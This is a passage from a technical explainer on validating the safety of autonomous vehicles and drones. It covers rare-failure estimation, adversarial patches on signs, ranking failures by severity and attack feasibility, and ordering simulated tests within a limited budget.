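| Pendulum | 20 | 2.0 | 81% | 53% | 6% |
| Car at a pedestrian crossing | 100 | 5.9 | 28% | 22% | 9% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 40 | 2.2 | 54% | 26% | 18% |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | 200 | 6.6 | 74% | 113% | 9% |

The "true" probabilities come from 10 million plain runs, in which the pendulum fell about 200 times. The resulting estimate has a standard error of about 7%, so a 6% error could come from that estimate as easily as from the method. None of the four experiments tested a learned perception model.

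### Mapping the failure region with a surrogate

Bayesian safety validation suits systems that are slow to simulate and report only a pass or a failure. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, fit a surrogate model that predicts how likely each disturbance is to cause a failure. In each round they choose three runs: one where the surrogate is least certain, one on the predicted edge of a failure region, and one drawn from a predicted failure region in proportion to *p*(*x*). After the last round they add up *p*(*x*) over the points where the surrogate predicts a failure. This step takes little enough compute to cover a grid of 250,000 points.

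Researchers tested a neural network intended to find the runway in an autonomous cargo aircraft's camera images. A flight simulator generated the images from the angle of approach and the distance to the runway. The network missed the runway in 571 of 999 runs (57.2%), but its estimated failure probability was 0.58%, which would give about six failures in 999 plain runs.

Nobody knows the true failure probability of the runway detector, but on three mathematical test problems with known answers, the estimates were within 1% after 999 runs. An experiment on one of these problems, which has two separate failure regions, shows why the method needs all three kinds of run. The estimate was off by 94% when all 90 runs were spent on refining edges, and by 3.6% when the researchers divided the same number of runs among the three kinds.

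The method has been shown to work mainly on scenarios described by one or two numbers, and a grid soon becomes impractical with more. The final estimate relies on the surrogate's predictions, so a small failure region counts as safe if no run has hit it. Moss and colleagues stress that the result depends largely on the assumed distribution of approaches, and suggest learning that distribution from flight records.

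### Dense reinforcement learning and its successors

Traffic is harder, because dozens of vehicles act at every moment. In 2023, Feng, Sun and colleagues trained the traffic around a simulated self-driving car to make the estimate as precise as possible (*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*). Most vehicles drove as people do in recorded data. At selected moments, a neural network set the probability that the most dangerous vehicle would make a hostile manoeuvre. This limits the problem of multiplying weights, because the ratio *p*/*q* stays at 1 wherever traffic behaves normally.

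Crashes are so rare that most training data contains nothing to learn from. The training is called "dense" because it discards the moments when no crash is near. On a 400 m stretch of two-lane highway, this removed 99.78% of the time steps.

The car crashed in 3.21 of every 1,000 runs in this hostile traffic and in about 1.6 of every 10 million in normal traffic, a rate about 20,000 times lower. After weighting, the crash rate from hostile traffic agreed with the rate from normal traffic within the precision of the experiment. This check is rough, because 234 million runs in normal traffic produced only about 37 crashes. The method needed about 91,000 runs to reach a 30% margin of error, compared with 190 million in normal traffic.

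A search can become better at causing crashes while estimating their frequency less accurately. In one variant of the training, Feng and colleagues let the network learn from traffic that it controlled itself. Crashes became much more frequent during training, but the resulting estimate of the crash rate was too low.

Later work built on this approach. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) used dense reinforcement learning to generate adaptive test environments. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues, who include several members of the 2023 team, used weighted hostile traffic to test the open-source driving system Autoware.Universe. From about 3,500 laps of a simulated test town with junctions and roundabouts, they estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles,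 about 1,000 times the rate for human drivers.

The test also found faults that nobody had put into a scenario. When another vehicle edged into a small roundabout at a particular position, the car replanned its path and then got stuck. The developers fixed this after the team reported it.

Without the car under test, the traffic model's simulated drivers crashed at a realistic rate, 2.93 times per million miles compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. But people may react differently to a self-driving car than to each other, and Liu and colleagues describe realistic human behaviour as an open problem. They also gave the car the true positions of all other vehicles, so its estimated crash rate excludes crashes caused by perception errors.

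The result is weak evidence of how efficient the method would be for a safe car. At three crashes per 1,000 miles, plain simulation would reach a 10% standard error after about 33,000 miles, but it would need about 33 million miles for a car as safe as a human driver.

The companion paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), cites a study in which over 90% of self-driving car crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. A proposal that produces only extreme situations could miss most of these crashes.

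### When an opponent chooses the disturbance

All these methods need a *p*(*x*), which the team does not have for the spoofed drone. The team can still calculate a failure probability if it specifies an attack policy, a rule by which the opponent chooses the drift *d*. For the 30-second attack in still air, that probability depends on how often the policy picks a value in the failure band.

| How the opponent chooses *d* | Attacks that succeed |
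| --- | --- |
| Always 1.0 m/s | 0% |
| Evenly between 0 and 5 m/s | 9.3% |
| Evenly between 0 and 1 m/s | 47% |
| Aims for 0.6 m/s, with a standard deviation of 0.1 | 97% |
| Always exactly 0.6 m/s | 100% |

The 9.3% figure applies to an opponent who knows nothing and never learns. Even that opponent has a 62% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. The rows near the bottom of the table better represent someone who has practised on a drone of the same model. A team that reports one figure should therefore report the success rate of the best attack within the limits it has set for the opponent, and state those limits.

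Importance sampling is still useful for the parts of the scenario that no opponent controls. The team can set *d* according to the policy, draw the gusts from a proposal distribution and weight only the gusts.

To get from attacks to flights, the team needs one more number. If a share *a* of flights come under attack, a share *s* of attacks succeed, and a share *b* of the other flights fail anyway, then

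P(failure per flight) = *a* × *s* + (1 − *a*) × *b*

The gust example gives *b* = 3.2 in 100,000, and an opponent who chooses well makes *s* = 1. If one flight in 10,000 is attacked, spoofing causes about three times as many failures as gusts, but if one in a million is attacked, gusts cause about 30 times as many. The simulator can estimate *s* for a stated policy and *b* for a stated wind model, but it gives no information about *a*. Past attacks are an uncertain guide to *a* because opponents may attack more often once they learn that an attack works.

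### When a search finds no failure

The meaning of a clean result depends on how the team chose its runs. Warner and colleagues drew their 2,000 plain runs independently from *p*(*x*), so the 3/*n* rule applies and gives a 95% upper bound of 0.15% on the truck's failure probability. The bound holds only for this cut-in manoeuvre and the assumed noise. The collisions that the searches found later are consistent with it, since they show only that the probability is above zero.

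The rule doesn't apply to 2,000 runs of an adversarial search, because each run depends on earlier ones and none is drawn from *p*(*x*). Importance sampling also gives no bound if no run fails. The estimate and the standard error calculated from the runs are then both zero, so the estimate looks exact even though a sample without failures is the least informative.

A search may also miss failures because of its settings. While tuning adaptive stress testing on the truck, Warner and colleagues varied the learning rate, which controls how much the search changes after each update. At 0.0003, 96% of 300 runs ended in a collision. At both 0.001 and 0.00005, only 3% did. A team that had tried only one of those two values might, with slightly worse luck, have found no collisions.

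A search that finds no failures can still support a limited claim. If the drone passes all 51 runs at constant drifts from 0 to 5 m/s in steps of 0.1 m/s, any range of drift speeds that still causes failure in still air is narrower than 0.1 m/s. If the drift can change every second for 30 seconds, the same coverage takes about 10⁵¹ runs, so the team has to judge the search by how well it finds known failures.

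The team can test its search by planting a known failure. After repairing the alarm, the drone team could put the old threshold back in a copy of the software and run the same search 20 times from different random seeds. If the search finds the old failure 19 times, it would probably also have found a failure in the repaired drone that was equally easy to find. If it finds the old failure only twice, the clean result is very weak evidence that the repaired drone has no such failure.

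## Ranking the failures found

A search can produce thousands of failed runs, but the drone team may only have time to fix two or three weaknesses before the next release. The number of runs that expose each weakness depends mostly on how the search picked its scenarios, so the team first groups the runs by failure mode and then ranks the modes.

### Sorting runs by cause

Failures that look the same from outside can have different causes. The drone might hit the line because a spoofer gave it a false position, or because its controller overcorrected after a gust. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, divide a machine's decision-making into perception, reasoning and action selection, and point out that a wrong response doesn't reveal which of these went wrong or whether a sensor had already failed. In two incidents, for example,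 a Tesla in semi-autonomous mode drove into a stationary fire engine at 60 mph. When the report appeared, investigators had not yet established whether the hardware had failed, the software had a defect or the cars had behaved as designed. Each cause would need a different repair. Sparrow and colleagues conclude that testers can't rely on black-box tests alone and need to record what happens inside the system.

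In a simulator, the team can also find a failure's cause by rerunning the flight with the same random seed and replacing one component's output with the true value. If a spoofed drone passes with a correct satellite position but still fails with a perfect camera estimate, the vision network did not cause the failure. Some failures need two causes at once, such as a fast drift while a light shines into the camera. Correcting either input would prevent the failure, so the team has to choose which correction to group it by.

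The surest check is to make the repair and rerun every failure in the group. Suppose the engineers lower the alarm's threshold from 0.8 to 0.3 m/s. Every 30-second attack now fails, because a drift too slow to trigger the alarm moves the drone no more than 9 m in that time. But a drift of 0.25 m/s that lasts 60 seconds still moves it 15 m, into the line, without triggering the alarm, so the repair doesn't cover the whole failure mode. An alarm that triggered once the satellite and camera positions were 5 m apart, however slowly they had separated, would stop both attacks.

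How failures are sorted into groups affects their ranking, because a group's frequency is the sum of the frequencies of its runs. Suppose low sun blinds the drone's camera on one flight in 100. If the team made a separate group for each of 400 equally common sun angles, each group would occur on one flight in 40,000, and a common weakness would look like 400 rare ones. Groups that are too broad combine failures that need different repairs. For example, "drone hits the line" would include failures caused by spoofing and failures caused by gusts.

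The runs in one group can also differ in severity. A 30-second spoofed drift of 0.4 m/s brings the drone to 3 m from the line, while a drift of 0.6 m/s makes it hit the line. For failures that happen by chance, the team can average the severity over the runs, weighting each run by its probability. For an attack, the team should use the severity of the worst run the opponent could cause, because the opponent chooses the drift.

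### Measuring severity on the whole system

Testing a learned component alone shows how often an attack causes it to make a mistake, but the rest of the system may correct that mistake or make it worse. Experiments with altered stop signs show that such tests can be misleading.

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) printed full-size stop signs carrying patterns from three published attacks, all designed to hide the sign from an object detector. They filmed the signs from 4 to 45 m away and measured how often four detectors missed them at each distance. In a driving simulator, they then dropped stop-sign detections at random, at the measured rates, while a complete driving system tracked objects, planned and braked. They ran each combination of attack, detector and speed (25, 30 or 35 mph) ten times.

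The detectors missed the sign between 5% and 71% of the time, depending on the attack and detector, but the simulated car never crossed the stop line. The attacks worked best at long range, where the sign looks small. At 30 mph the car needed about 15 m to stop. Under one of the attacks, the detector still found the sign in 90% of frames between 15 and 20 m, so the car had detected the sign before it had to brake.

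Redesigning the attacks for the distances that mattered raised the share of runs in which the car crossed the stop line from zero to about 70% on average, so the original result doesn't show that the car was safe. That result also depended on the car's settings. With gentler braking at 35 mph, one of the unmodified attacks succeeded in 20% of runs with one tracker setting and 50% with another. A published T-shirt pattern that hides pedestrians caused collisions in about 47% of runs without any redesign. A team therefore can't estimate severity by applying a fixed reduction to component results.

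The same research group also tested commercial cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024). They borrowed or rented four recent car models from best-selling brands and drove them past altered stop and speed-limit signs at 5 mph. They tested 30 combinations of three published attacks, two openly available models for computing the alterations, and the signs each car could recognise, with three runs per combination. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign to the driver when it should have.

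The attack never worked in 28 combinations and worked every time in the other two. Its overall success rate was 6.7%, whereas the original papers reported an average of 51.6% for attacks transferred between models.

Wang, Xie and colleagues suggest that memory is a major reason. They showed a sign to each of four stationary cars for one second, hid it for a minute, and then drove the car past the spot. Three of the cars still had the sign in memory. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign, but an attack that makes a fake sign appear has to work only once. If there are five independent moments and an attack works half the time at each, it hides a real sign with a probability of 0.5⁵, or about 3%, and makes a fake one appear with a probability of about 97%. Two attacks with the same success rate against the detector can therefore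 have very different success rates against the car.

Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the car without it also resisted every attack and the only car that the attacks fooled had it. The patterns may not have worked on models other than the ones used to compute them. The tests were also small, and three runs without a success leave a 95% upper bound of 63% on an attack's success rate. Hiding a sign is harder at 5 mph than at normal speed because the car has more time to detect it. The study also measured only what the car displayed, not how it moved. The low success rate is no reason to dismiss such attacks, since an earlier paper, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), reported that altered signs consistently fooled a commercial system in real driving.

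How long an attack lasts can decide whether it has any effect. *Dynamic Deception* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) simulated pedestrians whose T-shirts carried a flower pattern that a detector mistakes for a stop sign. One pedestrian never made the car stop in ten runs, and neither did two standing pedestrians who each wore half of the pattern. When the two walked alongside the car and stayed in its view, the car came to a full stop in up to half of the runs.

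Some newer driving systems use a single network to plan a path from camera images, so they may have no separate tracker to correct a detector's mistake. In tests of such planners, *Off the Rails* (2026) found an average collision rate of 13.6% with a patch placed in the scene and 38.4% when the attack altered the camera image directly. On one recorded drive, a random pattern had a "success rate" of 100% against one planner without changing its collision rate. Two other planners collided in 16.7% of cases without a patch and 33.3% with one. Severity should therefore include only the harm that the attack adds.

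Failures can also be ranked by the kind of harm they cause. *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats a car freezing as low-severity and a car leaving the road or its route as high-severity. The severity of a freeze depends on the surroundings, since stopping on a motorway can be very dangerous.

The example drone shows how a system can make a component's mistake worse. Suppose a printed pattern on a pylon makes the vision network's distance estimate change faster than 0.8 m/s. The satellite and camera positions then diverge fast enough to trigger the alarm, so the drone rejects an accurate satellite signal and relies on the camera's wrong position. Testers who examined only the network would record the wrong distance but miss that the alarm had removed the drone's only protection against it.

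### Three ways to rank

Suppose the team has sorted its failures into five modes and rated how severely each affects the complete drone. A rating of 1 means a few lost minutes, 2 a lost inspection, 3 a lost drone and 4 damage to the power line. The printed decoy is a picture of a cracked insulator, which the drone wastes time photographing. The team has also rated the feasibility of the attacks from 1 (very hard) to 4 (easy). All the figures are invented.

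Expected harm is frequency times severity. The team knows roughly how often strong gusts and low sun occur, so it can calculate their expected harm. For the attacks, it can multiply severity by feasibility instead. The third rule ranks by worst-case severity alone.

| Failure mode | Severity | Frequency or feasibility | Expected harm per 100,000 flights | Severity × feasibility | Worst-case severity |
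| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow position drift | 4 | feasibility 2 | unknown | 8 | 4 |
| Strong gust | 4 | 3 in 100,000 flights | 12 | does not apply | 4 |
| Low sun in the camera | 2 | 1 in 100 flights | 2,000 | does not apply | 2 |
| Printed decoy | 1 | feasibility 4 | unknown | 4 | 1 |
| Jamming with link loss | 2 | feasibility 3 | unknown | 6 | 2 |

The top failure depends on the ranking rule. Ranking by expected harm puts low sun first, far ahead of gusts. Ranking by severity times feasibility puts slow drift first, and low sun and gusts drop out because they are not attacks. Ranking by worst-case severity puts drift and gusts joint first, ahead of low sun.

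The team can't rank the attacks by expected harm because the simulator gives no information about how often they will happen. If every spoofing attack succeeds and attackers target one flight in a million, the expected harm of slow drift is 0.4 per 100,000 flights, well below that of gusts. If they target one flight in 100, the expected harm rises to 4,000 per 100,000 flights, twice that of low sun.

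Ranking by worst-case severity avoids the problem and covers every row. Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2006) argue in *Defending Critical Infrastructure* that it is prudent to assume that terrorists will do as much damage as their resources allow and have all the information they need. That is a reasonable assumption about a determined opponent, but not about wind, which isn't directed at the drone's weak points. Ranking by severity alone also gives equally severe attacks the same rank, even if one takes experts six months and anyone could carry out the other in an afternoon. With only four severity levels, many failure modes will tie.

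The numbers in different columns have no common unit, so a team can't sort all the failures into a single list. It can keep one list for chance failures, ranked by expected harm, and another for attacks, ranked by severity and feasibility. Managers then have to decide how much effort to put into each list, and they should do so openly, because no formula in the table covers that decision.

### Rating how feasible an attack is

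The National Academies advise testers to distinguish attacks that a capable opponent could carry out in practice from academic ones that would be impractical against systems in service. A feasibility rating is a way of recording that judgement. The most developed scheme comes from ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles. As Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, explain, the standard doesn't prescribe one method but gives three as examples. The most detailed adds up points for five factors:

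- elapsed time, from 0 points for up to a day to 19 for more than six months
- expertise, from 0 for a layman to 8 for several experts
- knowledge of the target, from 0 for public information to 11 for strictly confidential information
- window of opportunity, from 0 for unlimited access to 10 for difficult access
- equipment, from 0 for standard tools to 9 for several custom-made ones.

More points mean a harder attack. A total of 13 or less means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. The drone team could rate the slow drift like this, first for the person who invents the attack and then for someone who follows published instructions.

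| Factor | Inventor | Points | Follower | Points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elapsed time | up to a month | 4 | up to a week | 1 |
| Expertise | expert | 6 | proficient | 3 |
| Knowledge of the drone | restricted | 3 | public | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | moderate | 4 | moderate | 4 |
| Equipment | specialised | 4 | specialised | 4 |
| Total | low feasibility (2) | 21 | high feasibility (4) | 12 |

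The drone is the same in both columns, but publication raises the attack's feasibility from low to high. Small disagreements about one factor can matter just as much. If the inventor needed up to six months instead of one, elapsed time would score 17 instead of 4, and the total would rise to 34, which rates the attack's feasibility as very low.

Breier and Hou found the same sensitivity when they rated four attacks on vehicle electronics. Three of the four ratings changed with the attacker's access or with whether the method was already known. One attack, which uses an electromagnetic pulse to disturb a chip while it checks its software, could receive any of the four possible ratings. For a failure with major impact, that attack's risk value ranged from 1 to 4 on the standard's five-point scale. Breier and Hou derived the points from published attacks. Other analysts might assign different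 points, which would add to the spread.

The standard's other two methods give steadier ratings by ignoring most of this information. One uses only how the attacker reaches the target, rating attacks over a network as highly feasible and attacks that need physical access as very hard. The other uses four measures from a common scoring system for software weaknesses, and Breier and Hou calculate that it also rates every physical attack as very hard. An analyst who classed the printed decoy as a physical attack would have to give it the lowest feasibility rating, although anyone with a printer could make one.

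To account for the effect of publication, certifiers of smart cards rate the effort of finding an attack separately from the effort of repeating it. The drone team could do the same and rank failures by the lower figure, because every drone of the same model has the same weakness. The team should also record the date of each rating and which attacker it assumed. If several routes lead to the same failure, the easiest should determine the rating. Breier and Hou examined ten published attacks on automotive components and found that seven used an existing mechanism, such as a debugging port or the update process, while only four attacked a cryptographic calculation. A team that rated only the sophisticated route would underestimate how easily an attacker could succeed.

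### What a product of ratings means

The ratings from 1 to 4 are ordinal, meaning they show order but not distance. A severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. Multiplying the ratings has no fixed meaning, because the result depends on which numbers the team chose to label the levels.

Suppose the team keeps its severity ratings and feasibility order but replaces the feasibility labels 1, 2, 3 and 4 with other increasing numbers.

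| Attack | Labels 1, 2, 3, 4 | Labels 1, 2, 4, 8 | Labels 1, 3, 9, 27 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow position drift | 4 × 2 = 8 | 4 × 2 = 8 | 4 × 3 = 12 |
| Jamming with link loss | 2 × 3 = 6 | 2 × 4 = 8 | 2 × 9 = 18 |
| Printed decoy | 1 × 4 = 4 | 1 × 8 = 8 | 1 × 27 = 27 |

All three attacks tie under the second set of labels, and their order reverses under the third, although no judgement about the drone or its opponents has changed.

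Expected harm has the same weakness if severity is ordinal. Suppose a lost inspection costs €500 and damage to the line costs €250,000. Over 100,000 flights, low sun causes 1,000 lost inspections, costing €500,000, and gusts damage the line 3 times, costing €750,000. Gusts now rank first, although low sun led by a wide margin when the severities were 4 and 2. Gusts rank first whenever damage to the line costs more than about 333 times as much as a lost inspection.

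An alternative to multiplying scores is a rating matrix, a table that assigns a risk level to each combination of severity and feasibility. ISO/SAE 21434 includes an example, and *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) reports several of its cells. An attack with severe impact and high feasibility gets 5, the top level. Severe impact with low feasibility gets 3, as does moderate impact with high feasibility. Slow drift would therefore get 3, and jamming and the decoy would get less. A matrix lets people see and dispute each trade-off, and nobody has to claim that a score of 8 means twice the risk of a 4. But someone still has to decide which combinations are equally bad, and the feasibility rating still comes from adding ordinal points.

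Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, notes that little research has tested whether risk matrices improve decisions. He shows that they can give very different risks the same rating, and can do worse than random choice when severe events are rare and mild ones are common. The drone's three attacks have a similar pattern, since the more severe ones are harder. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for replacing ratings with measured quantities, ranges and probability distributions.

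The drone team can follow that advice for wind and sun, where it has data, and for the cost of each failure, which an insurer or the line's owner could estimate. A range is often enough. If damage to the line costs between €200,000 and €2 million and a lost inspection costs about €500, gusts rank first anywhere in that range. Measurements are much harder to get for attacks. A range such as "between one flight in a million and one in 100" is more honest than a single number, but as the spoofing example showed, it can leave an attack anywhere on the list.

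Where only ratings are available, the team can check which comparisons hold under any set of labels. One attack always ranks above another if it is rated at least as high on both severity and feasibility, and higher on one of them. For example, slow drift would always rank above an attack with a severity of 3 and a feasibility of 2. None of the three attacks in the table ranks above another in this way, so their order depends on how the team weighs severity against feasibility. The team should also move each uncertain rating up and down by one level and report whether the top of the list changes. If it does, discussing that rating is a better use of time than refining the formula.

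### When the opponent moves to another weakness

Even a perfect ranking can mislead a team if it treats attacks as though they were weather. Repairing the drone's trouble with gusts doesn't make low sun more common, so the benefits of the two repairs add up. An opponent who finds one attack blocked can try another. If the opponent can carry out every attack on the list and wants to do as much harm as possible, the harm from the next attack is

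harm = the highest severity among the attacks that still work

For the drone this is 4. If the team repairs jamming and the decoy but leaves slow drift, it stays at 4, so the two repairs gain nothing against this opponent. If the team repairs only slow drift, it falls to 2, because the opponent switches to jamming. If the team ranked the failures by scoring each one separately, it would credit this repair with a reduction of 4 instead of 2.

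Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, give an example in which the attacker learns something the defender doesn't know. Both sides believe that attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B a 60% chance. A successful attack kills a million people. The defender can either protect strongly against one attack, which reduces the deaths to 100,000, or protect weakly against both, which reduces them to 200,000. B looks like the attacker's better choice, so a defender using an ordinary ranking would concentrate on B.

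But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work. There is a 60% chance that it will, in which case the attacker chooses B. Otherwise the attacker switches to A, which has a 30% chance of working. Protecting strongly against B saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives on average. Protecting weakly against both saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000. The defender does better by covering both, even though everyone's initial estimates of the two attacks were right. A drone's opponent can do similar research by buying the same model and practising on it.

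An opponent who learns the ranking may change its plans in response. Brown and Cox imagine an attacker who knows how the defender has ranked five attacks. The attacker avoids the top two, expecting the defender to have prepared for them, and the bottom two, which look unlikely to succeed, so it picks the middle one. The defender's estimates are then wrong because the attacker has read them. A drone team therefore has good reason to keep its ranked list secret, especially the failures it has not yet fixed.

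Experts disagree about whether to assign probabilities to attacks. Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic risk analysis and terrorism risk*, defended the practice after a US National Research Council committee called it problematic because terrorists adapt. Brown and Cox quote them as seeing "no fundamental difference" between such probabilities and those for natural hazards, since both depend on what the analyst currently knows. Brown and Cox reply that an attack depends on what the attacker knows. They recommend considering every probability consistent with the defender's information and choosing the action with the smallest worst-case expected loss.

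With the cost figures above, this rule strongly favours repairing slow drift. If up to one flight in 100 comes under a spoofing attack, leaving the drift unrepaired could cost €250 million over 100,000 flights, while gusts would cost €750,000. But this ranking depends almost entirely on the upper limit of one in 100, which nobody has measured. If the limit were one in a million, the drift would cost at most €25,000 and the gusts would come first. The rule lets the team avoid relying on a single guess of the attack rate, but they still have to justify the range they choose.

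Game theorists study this kind of problem as a security game, in which a defender divides limited protection among several targets and an attacker picks one. According to *Security Game with Non-additive Utilities and Multiple Attacker Resources* (2017), the US Coast Guard and the Federal Air Marshals Service use such models. The defender protects targets at random so that the attacker can't predict which are exposed. A drone team usually can't copy this, because every drone runs the same software. Sparrow and colleagues warn that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same way, possibly at the same time. The team should account for this when it rates severity.

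Repairs that block several attacks are therefore especially valuable. Powell (2007), in *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, distinguishes between guarding a single site and spending on border defence or intelligence, which can protect every site. For the drone, a simple distance sensor that works without satellites or cameras could prevent a collision with the line whether the cause was spoofing, a printed pattern or a gust. The sensor might look too expensive if it were judged against only one row of the table.

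Real opponents can't always switch to another attack. Someone who can print a decoy can't necessarily build a spoofer, so fixing the weakness that the decoy exploits still stops that person. A repair may also make an attack harder without blocking it, which reduces the number of people who could carry it out. The team can work through its list once for each kind of opponent, crossing out the attacks beyond that opponent's means and looking for the worst one left.

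The team has to do this again after every repair, because a repair can make another attack easier. Lowering the alarm's threshold from 0.8 to 0.3 m/s blocks many spoofing attacks, but a printed pattern then needs to shift the camera's distance estimate by only 0.3 m/s to make the drone reject a good satellite signal. An opponent who can no longer use the slow drift might find the printed-pattern attack before the team does.

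## Dividing a limited test budget

Suppose the drone team has retrained its vision network and wants to release it tomorrow. It has 5,000 scenarios from earlier campaigns, and each takes a minute to simulate because the computer has to draw the camera images. Running them all would take almost three and a half days. The team has 12 hours, enough for 720 runs, and it also wants to try conditions that nobody has tested before.

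Test selection shortens regression testing by running only some of the old tests, usually those most relevant to the change or most likely to fail. Test prioritisation keeps all the tests but orders them so that failures should appear early, and the team can stop when time runs out.

### Scoring an order of tests

The usual score for an order is the average percentage of faults detected (APFD):

APFD = 1 − (TF₁ + TF₂ + … + TFₘ)/(*n* × *m*) + 1/(2*n*)

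Here *n* is the number of tests, *m* is the number of faults they reveal, and TFᵢ is the position of the first test that reveals fault *i*. Suppose ten tests reveal three faults. If the faults first appear at positions 2, 5 and 9, the score is 1 − 16/30 + 1/20, or 0.52. If they appear at positions 1, 2 and 3, it is 1 − 6/30 + 1/20, or 0.85.

When each fault has its own test, a random order scores 0.5 on average and the best possible order scores 1 − *m*/(2*n*). The 0.85 above is therefore the highest score possible for that suite, while a suite in which one test in 100 fails can reach 0.995.

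APFD treats all faults as equally bad and all tests as equally long. A variant called APFDc weights both:

APFDc = Σ *f*ᵢ*R*ᵢ / (*T* × Σ *f*ᵢ)

where *f*ᵢ is the severity of fault *i*, *T* is the running time of the whole suite, and *R*ᵢ is the running time left when the fault appears, counted from the middle of the test that reveals it. With equal severities and equal test lengths, it gives the same result as APFD.

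The weights can change the score greatly. Suppose the fault at position 9 causes €250,000 of damage to the power line, while the other two each require a €500 inspection. The first order's score drops from 0.52 to 0.15. If the faults are instead equally severe, but the first test, which passes, takes 11 minutes and the others take one minute each, the same order scores 0.26. Moving the long test to the end raises the score to 0.81, whereas plain APFD rises only from 0.52 to 0.62.

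### Ordering simulated driving tests

Birchler, Khatiri and colleagues (2021), in *Single and Multi-objective Test Cases Prioritization for Self-driving Cars in Virtual Environments*, treated all faults as equally severe when calculating APFDc, because they knew of no method for measuring the severity of driving faults. Their tool, SDC-Prioritizer, orders tests that check whether a simulated car stays in its lane. It describes each road by features that are known before the test runs, such as its length and number of turns. An evolutionary search then looks for an order that puts short tests and dissimilar roads first.

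In one experiment, 1,045 of 5,630 tests failed, and the suite took 106 hours to run. In the first 20% of that time, SDC-Prioritizer's order revealed 845 failures, compared with 225 for the best random order. A simpler greedy method revealed 760 by repeatedly picking the test that, per unit of running time, differed most from those already chosen. Across three sets of tests, the average APFDc was about 0.82 for SDC-Prioritizer, 0.80 for the greedy method and 0.50 for random order. Most of the gain therefore came from preferring short and varied tests, which a team can do without SDC-Prioritizer's evolutionary search, though that search took less than 13 minutes.

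Both driving programs in the study knew the shape of the road and did not rely on a camera, so road shape may predict failures less well for a system that depends on vision. For the drone, the team would want to add features such as the sun's angle and the background behind the line.

Later tools learn from past results which roads cause failures. *ITEP4SDC at the SBFT 2026 Tool Competition* (Gullu, Shah and Pfahl, 2026) describes ITEP4SDC, which divides a road into segments and uses a neural network to predict the chance of failure from their curvature, length and angles. The tests most likely to fail run first.

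Two competitions compared such tools in 2026, one at the software testing conference ICST and one at the workshop SBFT. The organisers drew suites of 10 to 200 tests at random from 32,580 recorded simulations and had each tool order them. *ICST Tool Competition 2026* (Aryan, Starace and colleagues, 2026) reports on four tools, and *SBFT Tool Competition 2026* (Aryan, Birchler and colleagues, 2026) reports on ITEP4SDC, the only entry in the SBFT competition.

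| Tool | Average APFD | Suites it managed to order | Average APFD if the team uses random order for the rest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoadFury | 0.80 | 100% | 0.80 |
| ITEP4SDC | 0.79 | 14.3% | 0.54 |
| EagleSemble | 0.78 | 14.5% | 0.54 |
| RTE4SDC | 0.77 | 100% | 0.77 |
| KSERESNET | 0.62 | 100% | 0.62 |
| Random order | 0.50 | 100% | 0.50 |

The published averages leave out the suites that a tool failed to order. The last column counts each of those suites as 0.50, which puts two of the apparent leaders barely above random. Both competitions also report a score that accounts for test duration, but its formula doesn't reduce to APFD when all tests take equally long, so the scores aren't comparable with SDC-Prioritizer's.

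Failures were very common in these recordings. In the previous year's contest, which used the same 32,580 tests, 38% of randomly picked tests failed, according to Birchler, Klikovits and colleagues (2025) in *ICST Tool Competition 2025*. If the share was similar in 2026, the best possible average was about 0.81, and RoadFury came very close. With so many failures, even running the tests in random order exposed the first one after an average of 146 seconds of simulated driving, compared with 52 seconds for RoadFury. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well such a tool would find the two or three failures left in a mature system.

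The competitions also count every failing test as a separate fault. Suppose the drone team adds 1,000 passing runs to its earlier collection of 990 slow-spoofing failures and 10 failures of another kind. One order runs all the slow-spoofing failures, then the other ten, then the passes. A second order starts with one failure of each kind, then runs the remaining failures and then the passes. If each failing test counts as a fault, both orders get the highest possible APFD, 0.75. If each failure mode counts once, the first order still scores 0.75 but the second scores almost 1, because the engineers see both kinds of failure within two minutes instead of 16 and a half hours.

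The team can avoid this by grouping similar tests before ordering them. A method presented at the software engineering conference SANER (2026) clusters similar roads, takes representatives from each cluster, and ranks them by road complexity, driving difficulty and past failures. Similar scenarios can still fail for different reasons, so the team should return to the remaining members of each cluster when it has time.

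### Skipping runs with predictable results

Ordering tests badly only delays some of them, but selecting a subset can mean that some never run. In the 2025 contest, five tools had to select tests that would fail. Of the tests selected by the best tool, ITS4SDC, 80% failed, compared with 38% of randomly selected tests. ITS4SDC also cut the simulation time per failure by 58%.

Birchler, Klikovits and colleagues do not report how many failing tests each tool left out, but their averages allow a rough estimate. A suite had about 181 tests, of which around 69 would fail. ITS4SDC picked about 68 tests and found about 55 failures, so it missed about a fifth of the failures. Another entry, DRVN Tool, picked only 14 tests per suite, so it found about ten failures and missed nearly 60. The share of its picks that failed, 74%, was almost as high as ITS4SDC's.

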